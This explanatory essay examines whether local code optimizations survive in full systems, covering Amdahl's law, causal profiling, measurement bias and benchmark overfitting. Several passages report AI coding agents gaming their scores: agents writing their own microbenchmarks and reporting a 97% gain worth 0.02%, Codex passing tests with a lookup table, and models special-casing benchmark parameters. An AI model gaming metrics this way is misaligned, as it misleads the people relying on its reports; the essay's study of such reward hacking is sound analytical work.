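# Checking whether local optimization gains survive in the full system

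## What does it mean for a local gain to survive?

Software engineers usually make a program faster one piece at a time. They rewrite a function and time the new version against the old. An improvement in one component, measured in isolation, is a local gain, and it may not make the whole program faster. A survival check tests whether the gain remains when the faster piece is put back into the full system, or run under conditions that weren't used to optimize it.

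Engineers were checking whether local gains survive in the full system before there were AI coding agents, the language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. Agents have made these checks more urgent because they produce optimizations faster than people can review them. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in August 2026 that shipped 3,000 changes, with the model Claude working in every discussion thread.

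A large gain on a benchmark can almost disappear in real use. In the spring of 2026, Anthony Shew left eight coding agents working unattended on Turborepo, a tool he maintains at the web company Vercel that schedules builds and other jobs in large code repositories. He asked each agent to speed up code that matters to running time and to support the speedup with benchmarks. According to his blog post, an agent would "chase the biggest number it could get", write a benchmark that produced such a number, and report a 97% improvement that came to 0.02% in real use. Vercel (2026) listed the post in its community digest for the week to April 3, and sysdesign-wiki's *Vercel — Making Turborepo 96% faster with agents, sandboxes, and humans* (2026) quotes it at length.

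If the 97% is a cut in running time, the code in the benchmark ran about 33 times as fast. The running time of the whole program fell by 0.02%. Shew (2026) reports in *Turborepo 2.9* that startup used to take 8.1 seconds on one of Vercel's own repositories, which has 1,037 packages. A 0.02% cut would save less than two milliseconds of that.

The agents could have found this out just by compiling their new versions and timing them on the repository they were working in, since Turborepo builds its own source code, but none of them did. Three of the eight still produced usable changes, one of which cut total running time by about 25%. Shew then switched to a supervised routine in which an agent profiled the program to see where the time went, he chose among its proposals, the agent wrote the code, and the whole program was timed to decide whether the change was worth keeping. That routine yielded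 more than twenty changes in four days, and the 8.1 seconds fell to 716 milliseconds.

This is one engineer's anecdote, and Shew identifies neither the model nor the change behind the two percentages. The supervised routine also added human judgment and better profiling data, so the result cannot be attributed to better measurement alone.

### Measuring the piece and measuring the whole

The agents' benchmarks were microbenchmarks, which time a small piece of code alone, usually in a loop on fixed inputs. An end-to-end measurement times the whole program or service while it does its real work. For Turborepo, Shew uses "Time to First Task", the wait between typing the command and the start of the first job. Engineers express either result as a speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. A speedup of 2× means half the time, and anything below 1× is a slowdown.

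In *Performance Tip of the Week #39*, Kennelly and Evlogimenos (2021) describe four levels of testing that engineers can use on search queries at Google: a microbenchmark of stepping through a list of search hits, a load test of a single server task, a load test of a whole cluster, and production. Each level takes longer than the one before and is more accurate. They write that it is not uncommon for microbenchmark and production results to disagree. Engineers still use the less accurate tests because faster results let them try more ideas.

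Much of the research on agents concerns GPU kernels. A GPU is a graphics processor, the chip that does the heavy arithmetic in machine learning, and a kernel is a program that runs one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels are convenient for agents to work on because they are short and easy to time, and a computer can check their output against a reference version. They are also about as isolated as code can be.

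### Search loops and reward hacking

Agents rarely write just one version of their code. In a search loop, a model proposes code, a test program scores it, and the loop keeps the best version and asks the model to improve on it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses about the simplest possible loop, with one current best kernel and one challenger per round. The model receives the current best, any compiler errors, and the speed and correctness of the last attempt on each measured setting. The challenger replaces the current best only if its score is strictly higher.

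The score in such a loop is a proxy, a measured number that stands in for the real goal. Running a month of production traffic to judge each candidate is impractical, so the loop uses a test that is easier to run and keeps or discards code based on the resulting score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that made a bad trade on this basis. The task was to write a C compiler, scored by the share of visible tests it passed. One attempt by OpenAI's agent Codex was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53%. In a later attempt, the agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler in advance and stored the outputs in a table. Its "compiler" compiled nothing and only recognized each program and looked up the output. It passed 97%, so the loop ranked it above the genuine compiler. On held-out tests, which the agent never saw, the genuine compiler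 passed 43% and the lookup table passed none. The score here measured correctness, but a loop that ranks code by speed can go wrong in the same way.

Reward hacking is the general name for raising a proxy without the improvement it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. The paper proves that when an agent may choose among all randomized strategies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behavior exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all behavior equally.

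By that standard, the percentages that the Turborepo agents reported were plainly hackable. The 97% change ranks above the 25% change by headline number but below it by real running time. Hackability, however, is a property of the metric and doesn't determine whether a particular change is a hack. That requires a threshold, and researchers have set different ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behavior as reward hacking when its true reward is lower than that of some baseline behavior. If the baseline is the unmodified program, only a change that makes the system worse qualifies. In an experiment on kernels, Zhao and colleagues count a change as a hack if its speedup is above 1.0× in isolation but not in the full workload, so a change with no real effect also qualifies.

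The Turborepo change, at 1.0002×, technically falls outside both definitions, but in practice the result would depend on chance. On his laptop, Shew could not tell a 2% improvement from a run that happened to have little noise, and this improvement is 0.02%, a hundredth of that size.

None of these definitions depends on what the agent intended. Gallego did not prompt any model to game the test, but some winning kernels still did, which he attributes to selection pressure alone. Zhao and colleagues likewise count any gap between visible and held-out results, whatever its cause. When they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. More often, an agent had written features that each worked alone but failed in combination. They also measured a gap of 14.5 percentage points in a C compiler that Claude had built under continuous human supervision and that had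 never been optimized on their tests. The compiler handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, because its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs.

### Two forms of the check

The more literal survival check is to run the optimized code inside a full workload. Zhao and colleagues let agents optimize 43 kernels for isolated speedup, then put each optimized kernel into the training of a complete machine learning model and measured the training speed. They warn that a large gain on a proxy such as isolated speedup "may vanish or reverse" in an end-to-end workload.

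The other form still tests the component on its own, but under different conditions. For each task, Gallego reserves one configuration (an input size, a set of parameters or a distribution of data) that the loop never uses. He scores the final kernel on it once, after the search ends. The specification given to the model already requires the code to work for any valid setting, so the test adds no new requirement.

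Each form can miss a problem that the other detects. A kernel that works equally well on every input will pass the held-out test even if it accounts for only a thousandth of the running time of any program people use, which makes its gain negligible in a full workload. Conversely, a full workload that uses the same input sizes as the benchmark will not expose code that is fast only at those sizes.

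### Four reasons a gain fails to appear

Some gains were never real, because the measured speedup came from code that skipped part of its job or from a timing error. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an edit that disables gradients, the quantities a model learns from during training. The operation then has less to compute, but it can't be used in a training run that needs those gradients.

Other gains appear only on the test, because the optimizer has fitted the code to it. In one of Gallego's cryptographic tasks, every measured configuration had a parameter *d* equal to 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the speed of the starting version on the measured configurations, but at only 0.90 times that speed on the held-out one, where *d* was 3. Overfitting can also be spread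 more widely than a single branch. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the blogger danluu describes having an agent work for a month on an engine for text-pattern searches, using a public benchmark suite to measure its progress. The engine ended up heavily overfit to that suite. Once the agent learned that a holdout benchmark existed, it generalized its optimizations enough for performance there to become "ok-ish".

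A gain can also be real but too small a part of the whole to notice, which is the most natural reading of the Turborepo case. sysdesign-wiki's *Microbenchmark-vs-end-to-end gap* explains this with Amdahl's law: speeding up a function that takes 1% of the running time can save at most 1% of the total. Given a component's share of the running time, the law predicts how much a local gain should save in the full system. The survival ratio is the measured saving divided by the predicted one. A change that saves only 0.02% may have a survival ratio of 1, in which case the full predicted gain survived but the agent worked on the wrong function.

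A local gain can also fail to carry over to held-out tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sped up one of Gallego's kernels by 1.40×, mostly at small sizes where arithmetic limited speed. At the larger held-out size, memory bandwidth limited both the old and new kernels, and the speedup was 1.01×.

Finally, a side effect elsewhere can cancel a gain that is real and large enough to matter. Kennelly and Evlogimenos collected several examples. Processors keep recently used instructions and data in a cache, a small, fast memory that all the code on a core shares. When Google engineers were tuning the routine that copies blocks of memory, the versions that ran fastest in microbenchmarks tended to be longer. They took up more of the cache and did worse in larger benchmarks than versions that had been slower in the microbenchmarks. Replacing a short calculation with a table of precomputed answers can backfire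 for a similar reason. The table stays in the cache during a microbenchmark, but in production other data may push it out, and fetching it again takes hundreds of processor cycles.

They also describe the reverse case, in which a local gain slows the full program. Google's memory allocator spends more than 70% of its fast-path cycles prefetching the next object it will hand out. Removing that step makes the allocator look much faster on its own, but the program that uses it gets slower because it now has to wait for the object to be fetched.

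Code that skips its job is reward hacking on almost any definition, and so is a branch written for the benchmark case, provided the definition does not require intent. A side effect in the cache is ordinary engineering bad luck. The change that was too small is harder to classify. The microbenchmark correctly showed that the function got faster, but the Turborepo agent had written that microbenchmark itself, and so had chosen its own measure of success. We can't tell from the 97% and 0.02% figures whether that was gaming or just poor judgment.

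The check reveals little about why a gain vanished, as three of Gallego's kernels show. Their held-out speedups were 1.01×, 1.01× and 1.02×, so all three gains vanished. One, which Gallego classes as gamed, was a fluid simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a special path for the benchmark's grid sizes. The one he classes as benign was the Gemini kernel that ran into the limit on memory speed. The one he classes as overfit, also by Gemini, had been 6.87 times as fast on evenly spread data, but its method broke down when the held-out data piled up on a few values. Gallego had to audit the code to tell them apart. Anyone who used the check to detect reward hacking would flag all three, and the memory-limited kernel would be a false alarm because its gain was legitimate. The opposite error is a miss, in which the check passes a hack.

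## How much of an honest gain should survive?

Optimizing a component can't save more than that component's share of the total running time, so most of a large local speedup usually disappears in the whole program even when nothing is wrong. Engineers need to know how much speedup to expect before they can tell whether too much has disappeared.

Programmers usually use Amdahl's law to calculate how much of a local gain should survive in the full system. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it at a conference in 1967. Programmers mostly use the law to calculate the speedup from adding processors, but it applies equally to any change that speeds up one part of a program and leaves the rest alone.

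### Amdahl's law and the survival ratio

Suppose a program takes time *T*, and one component accounts for a share *p* of it. The component takes *pT* and everything else takes (1 − *p*)*T*. An optimization then makes the component *s* times as fast. Its time falls to *pT*/*s* while the rest stays the same, so the program now takes *T*(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). Dividing the old time by the new one gives the law:

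overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 2, the new running time is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the old one, a speedup of 1.053×. Even if the component took no time, the speedup would be only 1.11×. A 1.25× speedup of a component that takes half the running time would save as much time as deleting the first component.

Amdahl's law is useful before optimization begins. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that profiles a whole machine learning model to see where the time goes, then uses the law to decide which kernels its agent should work on first.

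The same law predicts that the optimization will save *p*(1 − 1/*s*) of the program's old running time. The survival ratio is the measured saving divided by this predicted saving. In the example, the predicted saving is 5%, so a measured saving of 4% gives a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is 0 if the program saves no time and negative if it gets slower. Although the ratio follows directly from the law, it isn't an established detector of reward hacking and has no tested threshold.

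Comparing a component's speedup with the full system's doesn't show how much of the gain survived, because it ignores the component's share of the running time. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation but sped up the full system by 1.25× at most. Without the kernels' shares, these figures are compatible with all the kernel gains surviving in full. A 1.25× speedup saves 20% of the running time. A kernel that runs 6.6 times as fast would save that much if it originally took 24% of the running time, and one that runs 1.6 times as fast would if it took 53%.

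The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*. If a profiler puts the component's share at 10% when it is really 8%, the 4% saving in the example means the whole gain survived, and the ratio should be 1 instead of 0.8. When the share is small, measurement noise can easily exceed the predicted saving.

The mechanism used to install a new component can also slow the system, regardless of the component's quality. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tests kernels by substituting them for those in a serving engine, the software that runs a language model for its users. It first ran the engine's original kernel through the substitution mechanism and found that the mechanism added little overhead. It then tested kernels of different speeds and found that faster ones reduced the time requests took.

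### Working backwards from published figures

Announcements often give a local gain and an overall gain but not the component's share of the running time. If the whole predicted gain survived, that share equals the overall saving divided by the local saving. For the Turborepo change, that is 0.02% divided by 97%, so the code the agent optimized would account for about 0.02% of the running time.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This sped up an important kernel in Google's Gemini models by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. The share is 4.3% if the kernel's running time fell by 23%, and 5.3% if the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, which cuts its running time by only 18.7%. The 1% is presumably rounded,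 and a true figure between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 2% and 8%.

Both shares are inferred by assuming that the gains survived, so they can't show that the gains did. If the Gemini kernel actually took 10% of training time, about half of the expected saving was lost, but the published figures would be the same. Someone would have to profile a training run to find out. The 1% saving does show that the change helped the whole system, which most kernel results don't show. The same announcement reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for another kernel, FlashAttention, but gives no figure for a full model. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, found that all but three of the kernel systems it covers mostly reported results for isolated operations.

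### Why the prediction can be wrong

The law can give the wrong answer even when the profile is accurate. According to the survey, it is "an idealized bound for a fixed workload", and communication, synchronization and memory effects can reduce the speedup programs achieve in practice.

The derivation above added up the time of the parts, which only works if they run one after another. Many programs do several things at once, so their running time depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that finishes last. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of a loading animation that plays while a file downloads. The animation code runs for as long as the download does, so a profiler ranks it highly, but making it faster won't make the file arrive sooner.

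They also wrote a small program to demonstrate the problem. It starts two threads, which run at the same time. One runs a function *a* for about 6.7 seconds, the other runs a function *b* for about 6.4 seconds, and the program ends when both have finished. A conventional profiler attributes 55% of the time to *a* and 45% to *b*. Applying Amdahl's law to the 55% predicts that removing *a* would cut the run time by more than half. It would actually cut it by 4.5%, because the program would still have to wait for *b*. That is a survival ratio of 0.08 for an honest optimization. Speeding up *b* alone would have a ratio of zero, because the program would still have to wait for *a*.

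The parts of a program also interfere with each other. Kennelly and Evlogimenos list resources that neighboring pieces of code compete for, including memory bandwidth, the processor's caches, network capacity and locks. The position of code in memory also affects its speed. They report swings of 20% in the measured speed of a memory-copying routine from this alone, and an edit to one function can shift the code next to it.

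Interference can leave a component with a smaller speedup inside the program than it had alone, but the loss of time may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a kernel runs 10 times as fast in isolation and only 5 times as fast in the full program. In isolation it saves 90% of its old time, and in the program it still saves 80%, which is a survival ratio of about 0.89. If it ran only twice as fast in the program, the ratio would be about 0.56. (The kernel's share cancels out of this calculation, provided that it is the same in both the prediction and the measurement.)

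Neither *p* nor *s* is a fixed property of the code. Kennelly (2023), in *Performance Tip of the Week #75*, timed two versions of a routine that reads whole numbers stored in a compact format. The first version contains branches, where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next, and the second avoids them. When the test looped over the same 512 numbers, the processor learned the pattern and predicted the branches almost perfectly. The first version took 2.05 nanoseconds per number and the second took 4.24, so removing the branches made the routine about half as fast. With 32,768 numbers, the pattern was too long for the processor to learn. The first version then took 7.97 nanoseconds and the second took 4.06, so the same change made the routine almost 2× faster. An engineer who measured only one of these sizes would use the wrong *s* in the law for the other.

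The share of time spent running kernels also changes with the load. In the systems that Lee and colleagues study, each step of a language model's work consists of running kernels, passing data between GPUs, and housekeeping on the CPU, and the load affects how the time divides among them. A kernel tuned for the small batches of a lightly used server can be slower than the original on the large batches of a busy one. Lee and colleagues therefore test each change at several levels of load, and testing five levels takes about 1.3 hours on a server with eight GPUs. The number of GPUs matters as well. In *GraniKV*, a paper on serving many requests that share a long prompt, Jeon and Yoo (2026) point out that communication takes up more of the time as GPUs are added, which limits the gain from a faster attention kernel.

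Every successful optimization changes how much of the running time each component takes. Once the component in the first example runs twice as fast, it takes 5.3% of the new running time instead of 10%, and doubling its speed again would save 2.6% instead of 5%. Engineers who use the old profile will overestimate the gain from the second change. Lee and colleagues say that a search loop has to diagnose the system again after each change it accepts, because the bottleneck may have moved.

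A change that saves nothing on its own can also become valuable when the bottleneck moves. In Curtsinger and Berger's two-thread program, halving the time of *b* saves nothing and halving the time of *a* saves only 0.3 seconds, but halving both saves about 3.35 seconds, half the total running time. A loop that tried the change to *b* first and timed the whole program would reject it, even though most of the eventual saving depends on it.

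### Measuring the effect with causal profiling

Curtsinger and Berger address these problems with causal profiling, which estimates by experiment how much a faster component would help the program. Their tool, Coz, slows down everything except that component, because it can't make arbitrary code faster on demand.

Suppose a function takes 10 milliseconds per call, and an engineer wants to know what would happen if it took 6. Each time the function runs, Coz pauses all the other threads for 4 milliseconds. Relative to those threads, the function is now 40% faster. Coz then subtracts the inserted pauses from the total running time. If the result is shorter than the original running time, a real optimization of that function should help. If the program was waiting for another thread, the pauses lengthen the run by their full amount, and the subtraction leaves no gain.

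Every millisecond, Coz samples which line each thread is executing, and it pauses the other threads when a sample lands on the line under test. It relies on samples because pausing the program at every call would distort the measurement. A pause of a quarter of a millisecond per sample imitates a 25% cut in the line's running time. Coz picks lines and pause lengths at random, and half of its experiments insert no pause, to provide a baseline. The engineer marks a point in the code where a unit of useful work, such as a database transaction, ends, and Coz measures how often the program reaches it.

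For the two-thread program, Coz's predictions were within half a percentage point of the correct values, a 4.5% limit for *a* and no gain for *b*. Its predictions were also very close in the two larger programs where Curtsinger and Berger could check them directly, though two programs is a small sample. In ferret, an image search program that passes each image through a series of stages, they moved threads into the indexing stage, which raised the throughput of the important line there by 27%. Coz had predicted a 21.4% improvement in the whole program, and they measured 21.2%. In a file compression program, Coz predicted a 9% improvement and they measured 8.95%.

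An ordinary profile can be far off. In SQLite, a widely used database, Coz identified three tiny functions that accounted for a combined 0.15% of the running time according to a standard profiler. By Amdahl's law, removing them entirely could save no more than that. Curtsinger and Berger edited seven lines to change how the program calls them, and the running time of their test workload fell by 25.6%. The survival ratio would be at least 170, so a ratio far above 1 can mean that the profiler's estimate of the functions' share was wrong.

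Coz also finds lines where a local speedup would slow the whole program. In a fluid simulation, threads that finished one phase waited for the others by repeatedly trying to take a shared lock. Speeding up the code just before this wait would have brought more threads to the lock at once and delayed the rest. Replacing the waiting mechanism with a standard one cut the running time by 37.5%.

For a survival check, a causal profile could replace *p*(1 − 1/*s*) as the predicted saving. Removing *a* from the two-thread program would then have a ratio close to 1 instead of 0.08, and nobody would mistake it for a hack. Profiling has fairly low overhead, adding 17.6% to the running time on average in Curtsinger and Berger's tests. But the prediction still applies only to the workload that the engineer runs, and Coz makes it with the old code in place, so it can't detect the new code's side effects.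 For the memory-copying routines at Google, Coz could have estimated the benefit of faster copying, but not the slowdown from the extra cache space that the faster versions needed.

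## How often did local gains vanish before AI agents wrote the code?

Local gains vanished in full systems long before AI agents wrote code, but no one seems to have measured how often. The evidence is case studies, mostly of compilers, browsers and data centers. They include optimizations that helped only a benchmark, others that slowed real programs, and a few changes that slowed one component but sped up the whole system.

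The most careful experiments come from compiler research. They also show that even timing the whole program can give the wrong answer about whether a local gain survives.

### Luck in whole-program measurements

Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and most offer several levels of optimization. The -O2 setting in gcc, a widely used C compiler, turns on a standard set of optimizations, and -O3 adds more. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) asked whether the extra optimizations make programs faster. They timed the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite of whole applications, and varied two details of the setup that shouldn't affect the result.

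One was the link order, the order in which the linker joins a program's separately compiled files into one executable. Across 33 link orders of perlbench, which runs Perl scripts, the speedup from -O3 ranged from 0.92× to 1.10×. (Elsewhere the paper puts the extremes at a 7% slowdown and an 8% speedup.) Repeated runs with the same link order gave nearly the same result, so ordinary timing noise doesn't explain the range. For five of the 12 programs, the link order determined whether -O3 seemed to help or hurt.

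They also varied the size of the Unix environment by adding a dummy variable that the programs never used. The environment is a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program when it starts. The measured effect of -O3 on lbm, a fluid simulation, went from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. The environment normally includes the user's name, so two engineers could in principle get opposite results because their names differ in length.

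Environment size and link order both change where a program's data or code sits in memory. The environment comes just before the stack, the area where functions keep their local variables, so a longer environment pushes those variables to different addresses, and processors handle some alignments of data faster than others. Mytkowicz and colleagues confirmed this by forcing the stack to start at the same address every time. Environment size then affected the -O3 speedup only in perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of its memory. Link order moves the code. On a simulated processor, they traced the swings in one program to whether a busy loop fitted into one cache line, the block of memory that a cache loads at a time.

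Testing more programs didn't solve the problem, because the average speedup across all 12 still varied by 7% among 66 setups. Choosing one good link order and keeping it didn't work either, because the best order on one processor was not the best on another. Deliberately varying the setup and averaging the results worked better. Over 484 combinations of link order and environment size, -O3 made perlbench an estimated 1.007 times as fast, give or take 0.003. A researcher who used only one setup could have honestly reported a substantial loss or a 10% gain, when the average effect was less than 1%.

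Most published gains were small enough for this kind of bias to matter. Mytkowicz and colleagues reviewed 133 papers from four leading conferences, 88 of which had a section on experiments. The median speedup among papers that reported one was 10%, and none of the papers dealt adequately with the bias. The reported gains may have been real, but readers couldn't rule out bias as the cause.

Curtsinger and Berger automated the averaging in *STABILIZER* (2013), two years before they published Coz. Their tool places every function, stack frame and dynamically allocated object at a random position in memory, then moves the functions and stack frames again every half second as the program runs. One run therefore samples many layouts, and the effects of lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. Total running times are also roughly normally distributed, which allows standard statistical tests.

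Curtsinger and Berger tried the tool on 18 programs from the same suite, using a different compiler, LLVM. Moving from -O2 to -O3 made a statistically significant difference to nine of the programs, three of which got slower. Over the whole suite, the p-value was 0.264, so if -O3 had no average effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. They concluded that the benefit of -O3 over -O2 was indistinguishable from random noise.

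Six programs did get significantly faster with -O3. The suite-wide test compares the average gain with how much gains vary between programs, so an optimization that helps some programs and hurts others can fail it. Even -O2, which significantly changed the speed of 17 of the 18 programs compared with -O1, missed the usual 5% threshold in the suite-wide test, with a p-value of 0.09. The safer conclusion is that -O3 helps some programs but has no reliable benefit for a typical one. A check that ran only one of these programs could pass or fail -O3, depending on the program.

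Almost every edit to a program moves some of its code in memory, so any before-and-after comparison measures the edit and the new layout together. Running each version a hundred times doesn't separate them, since every repeat of a version can have the same layout. If a real optimization makes a component faster but the whole program comes out 3% slower, the new layout may be the cause, in which case flagging the optimization would be a false alarm. A worthless edit can appear to give a 3% gain for the same reason.

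Engineers sometimes use this sensitivity on purpose. According to Kennelly and Evlogimenos, Google's compression library Snappy contained "load bearing nops" for several years. A nop is an instruction that does nothing, but these shifted the code after them so that an important loop sat at a favorable address. Deleting them would have slowed the program without changing its output.

### Optimizing for the benchmark

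Memory layout can create or hide a gain by accident. Other gains existed only on the benchmark because engineers had spent years working to improve its score.

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, in Google's Chrome browser and, through Node.js, on servers. In 2012 Google released Octane, a suite of 17 JavaScript tests designed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier microbenchmarks. The V8 team withdrew its support for the suite in April 2017 in a post titled *Retiring Octane*, which says that Octane led to real progress at first. Engines scored higher if they ran heavy computations quickly and avoided long pauses while cleaning up memory, and browsers got better at both.

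By 2015 most engines had the optimizations Octane rewarded, and higher scores brought less and less improvement on real pages. The V8 team compared Octane with loading common websites such as Facebook and Wikipedia. The benchmark barely exercised the parser, which reads a page's code before it runs, or the parts of the browser that load the page. Its code also didn't look much like the code modern web frameworks produce.

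Some optimizations that raised the Octane score made real programs slower. Octane rewards aggressive inlining, in which the engine copies a function's body to the places that call it. This avoids the time spent on calls, but the engine has more code to compile and uses more memory, which outweighed the benefit on real pages. An optimization for checking an object's type, tuned to a few cases in Octane, significantly slowed Node.js applications. A method for predicting which objects will stay in memory for a long time is useful in general, but the version tuned to Octane slowed pages built with the Ember framework.

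A test in the suite contained a bug that made it compare two objects as if they were numbers. Engines that exploited the bug gained about 15% on the benchmark, but the optimization had no effect on real programs and made more general improvements to comparisons harder to write.

The V8 team doesn't say how large the slowdowns in real programs were, so they can't be compared with the gains on Octane. Still, the team was describing problems with its own benchmark and optimizations, which makes its account more credible than a competitor's complaint. Engineers on other browsers noticed that Octane also seemed to penalize a useful optimization, lazy parsing, in which the engine delays reading code until the page needs it. Real pages contain a lot of code that never runs, so lazy parsing helps most of them load faster. A search loop that used Octane as its score could have rejected it.

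Replacing small tests with whole applications doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting. SPEC, which published the suite used in the compiler experiments, later released a successor called CPU2017. One of the tests in CPU2017, xalancbmk, is a complete program that converts XML documents into other formats. By the end of January 2024, SPEC had ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler contained an optimization aimed at this test. In a note attached to one server's published result, SPEC (2023) wrote that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with narrow applicability. SPEC kept the old results in its database with the note attached and stopped publishing new results that used the optimization.

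The ruling affected over 2,500 results according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, and over 2,600 according to Tom's Hardware. ServeTheHome also compared two servers whose Intel processors had nearly identical core designs. The newer server had higher clock speeds, and its result came from a later compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten tests and clearly slower on xalancbmk. The site estimated from this that the optimization had raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage.

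That estimate is rough, since the servers had different processors and manufacturers as well as different compilers. But the overall score is the geometric mean of ten results, so xalancbmk alone would have to run about 1.6 times as fast to raise it by 5%.

SPEC based its ruling on how the optimization worked, and its note includes no measurements of other programs. The case closely resembles the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with a special path for the benchmark's value of *d*. Timing the complete program would not have exposed the problem, because the optimization targeted that program, but testing a different XML program or different documents might have. The server makers who submitted results may not have known about the optimization, since it was inside a compiler they had bought or downloaded.

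### What microbenchmarks leave out

Google's performance engineers have written unusually detailed accounts of how their own small tests mislead them. The simplest failure is a test that measures nothing. When Kennelly first timed the number-reading routine whose speed depends heavily on the amount of data, the benchmark reported 0.000 nanoseconds per number. Nothing in the test used the numbers, so the compiler had deleted the code that read them. He got a plausible time only after telling the compiler to treat the result as needed.

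Kennelly's next tests worked correctly but were too easy. The routine reads numbers that take up one to five bytes each. When every number in a test had the same length, the slowest case, five-byte numbers, took 3.27 nanoseconds per number. Kennelly then tried a more realistic mixture, in which most numbers were small and the average length was about 2.6 bytes. There was less data to read, but each number took 5.66 nanoseconds because the processor could no longer predict where one would end and the next begin. An engineer who looked only at the uniform tests would have underestimated how long the routine takes in real use.

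A series of small gains can also add up to a loss. The standard C library routine memcmp compares two blocks of memory. Programmers had added special code for many block lengths, and Kennelly and Evlogimenos say that microbenchmarks entirely justified each addition. Together, the additions brought the routine to about 6 kilobytes of instructions. At Google, it then pushed other functions out of the processor's cache, as the longer memory-copying routines had.

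When a gain disappears at the next level of testing, Kennelly and Evlogimenos advise engineers to find out why and then fix the microbenchmark, because it probably isn't measuring what they intended. Under this advice, the lost gain is evidence about the benchmark, and whoever wrote the optimization may have done nothing wrong.

They also suggest testing extremes. When Google engineers developed a new hash table (a structure for looking up stored items quickly), they timed each operation with its data always in the cache and then with its data never in the cache. Neither test is realistic, but a change that helps in one and does no harm in the other is more likely to be a real improvement than a change tested only with everything in the cache.

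### Slower components that made the whole system faster

In all of these failures, a local gain was worth less than it seemed. Google has also documented changes that looked bad locally but turned out to be valuable.

*Beyond malloc efficiency to fleet efficiency* (Hunter, Kennelly and colleagues, 2021) describes a redesign of TCMalloc, the memory allocator whose prefetching step slows the allocator but speeds up the programs that use it. The redesign applies the same idea on a larger scale. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. The processor keeps recent translations in a small table and does a slow lookup when one is missing. At Google, programs spent about 20% of processor cycles waiting for these lookups. A table entry usually covers 4 kilobytes of memory. With huge pages, it covers 2 megabytes, or 512 times as much, according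 to Google Cloud.

An allocator can't change which data a program uses, but it does choose where to put the data. The redesigned version packs objects tightly into as few huge pages as possible, so that the same number of table entries covers more of what the program needs. Choosing a good place takes extra work. In the slides for their talk, Hunter and colleagues put the idea in one line: "malloc can get slower, while the program gets faster." (Malloc is the function that C programs call to request memory.)

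They tested the new version in Google's own production applications. Seven of them have figures for both throughput and the share of processor cycles spent in the allocator:

| Application | Change in throughput per CPU | Allocator's share of cycles, before | Allocator's share of cycles, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ads1 | +2.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| ads2 | +3.4% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| ads3 | +0.5% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
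| ads4 | +6.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| ads5 | +1.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| ads6 | +15% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Spanner (a database) | +6.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

All seven applications did more work per processor, although the allocator's share of the cycles went up in five of them. In ads2, each request used about 25% more allocator time, but the rest of the program ran faster and total processor time per request fell by about 3%. The survival ratio is misleading in a case like this. Amdahl's law would predict a loss of about 0.7% from the slower allocator alone, so the measured saving gives a ratio of about −5. A negative ratio would normally mean that a local gain had slowed the program, but in ads2 the change slowed the allocator and sped up the program as a whole.

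The average improvement was 7.7%, but it would be about 5% without the machine learning system TensorFlow, which gained 26%. Hunter and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment, switching on the new allocator for 1% of Google's machines and comparing them with another 1% that kept the old one. The number of instructions executed per cycle rose by 1.2%. This can't be compared directly with the 7.7%, which measures application throughput, because Google wasn't collecting throughput in the larger experiment. Hunter and colleagues argue that throughput improved by more than instructions per cycle did, but in five of the seven applications above, they measured a smaller improvement in throughput. The throughput gain across all of Google remains unknown.

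The other case involves prefetchers, circuits in modern processors that guess which data a program will need next and fetch it from memory in advance. Chip designers commonly tune them on benchmark suites such as SPEC's. *Limoncello* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that this tuning worked poorly in Google's data centers, where many programs share each machine and compete for access to memory. A wrong guess wastes memory bandwidth that another program could have used. On recent servers, memory bandwidth ran out when the processors were only 40% to 60% busy, below Google's target of 70% to 80%.

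With the prefetchers switched off, programs failed to find their data in the cache 20% more often, so anyone who judged the change by cache misses would have rejected it. But each access to main memory took 15% less time because there was less traffic to wait behind.

The effect on real workloads was mixed. A search application handled over 10% more queries per second, and a server running a machine learning model handled over 30% more. Other workloads slowed down, and performance across Google's machines fell by 5% on average. The profiles showed that the losses were concentrated in a few common operations that read through memory in order, such as copying, compressing and hashing data, because the hardware had been good at predicting which data they would need.

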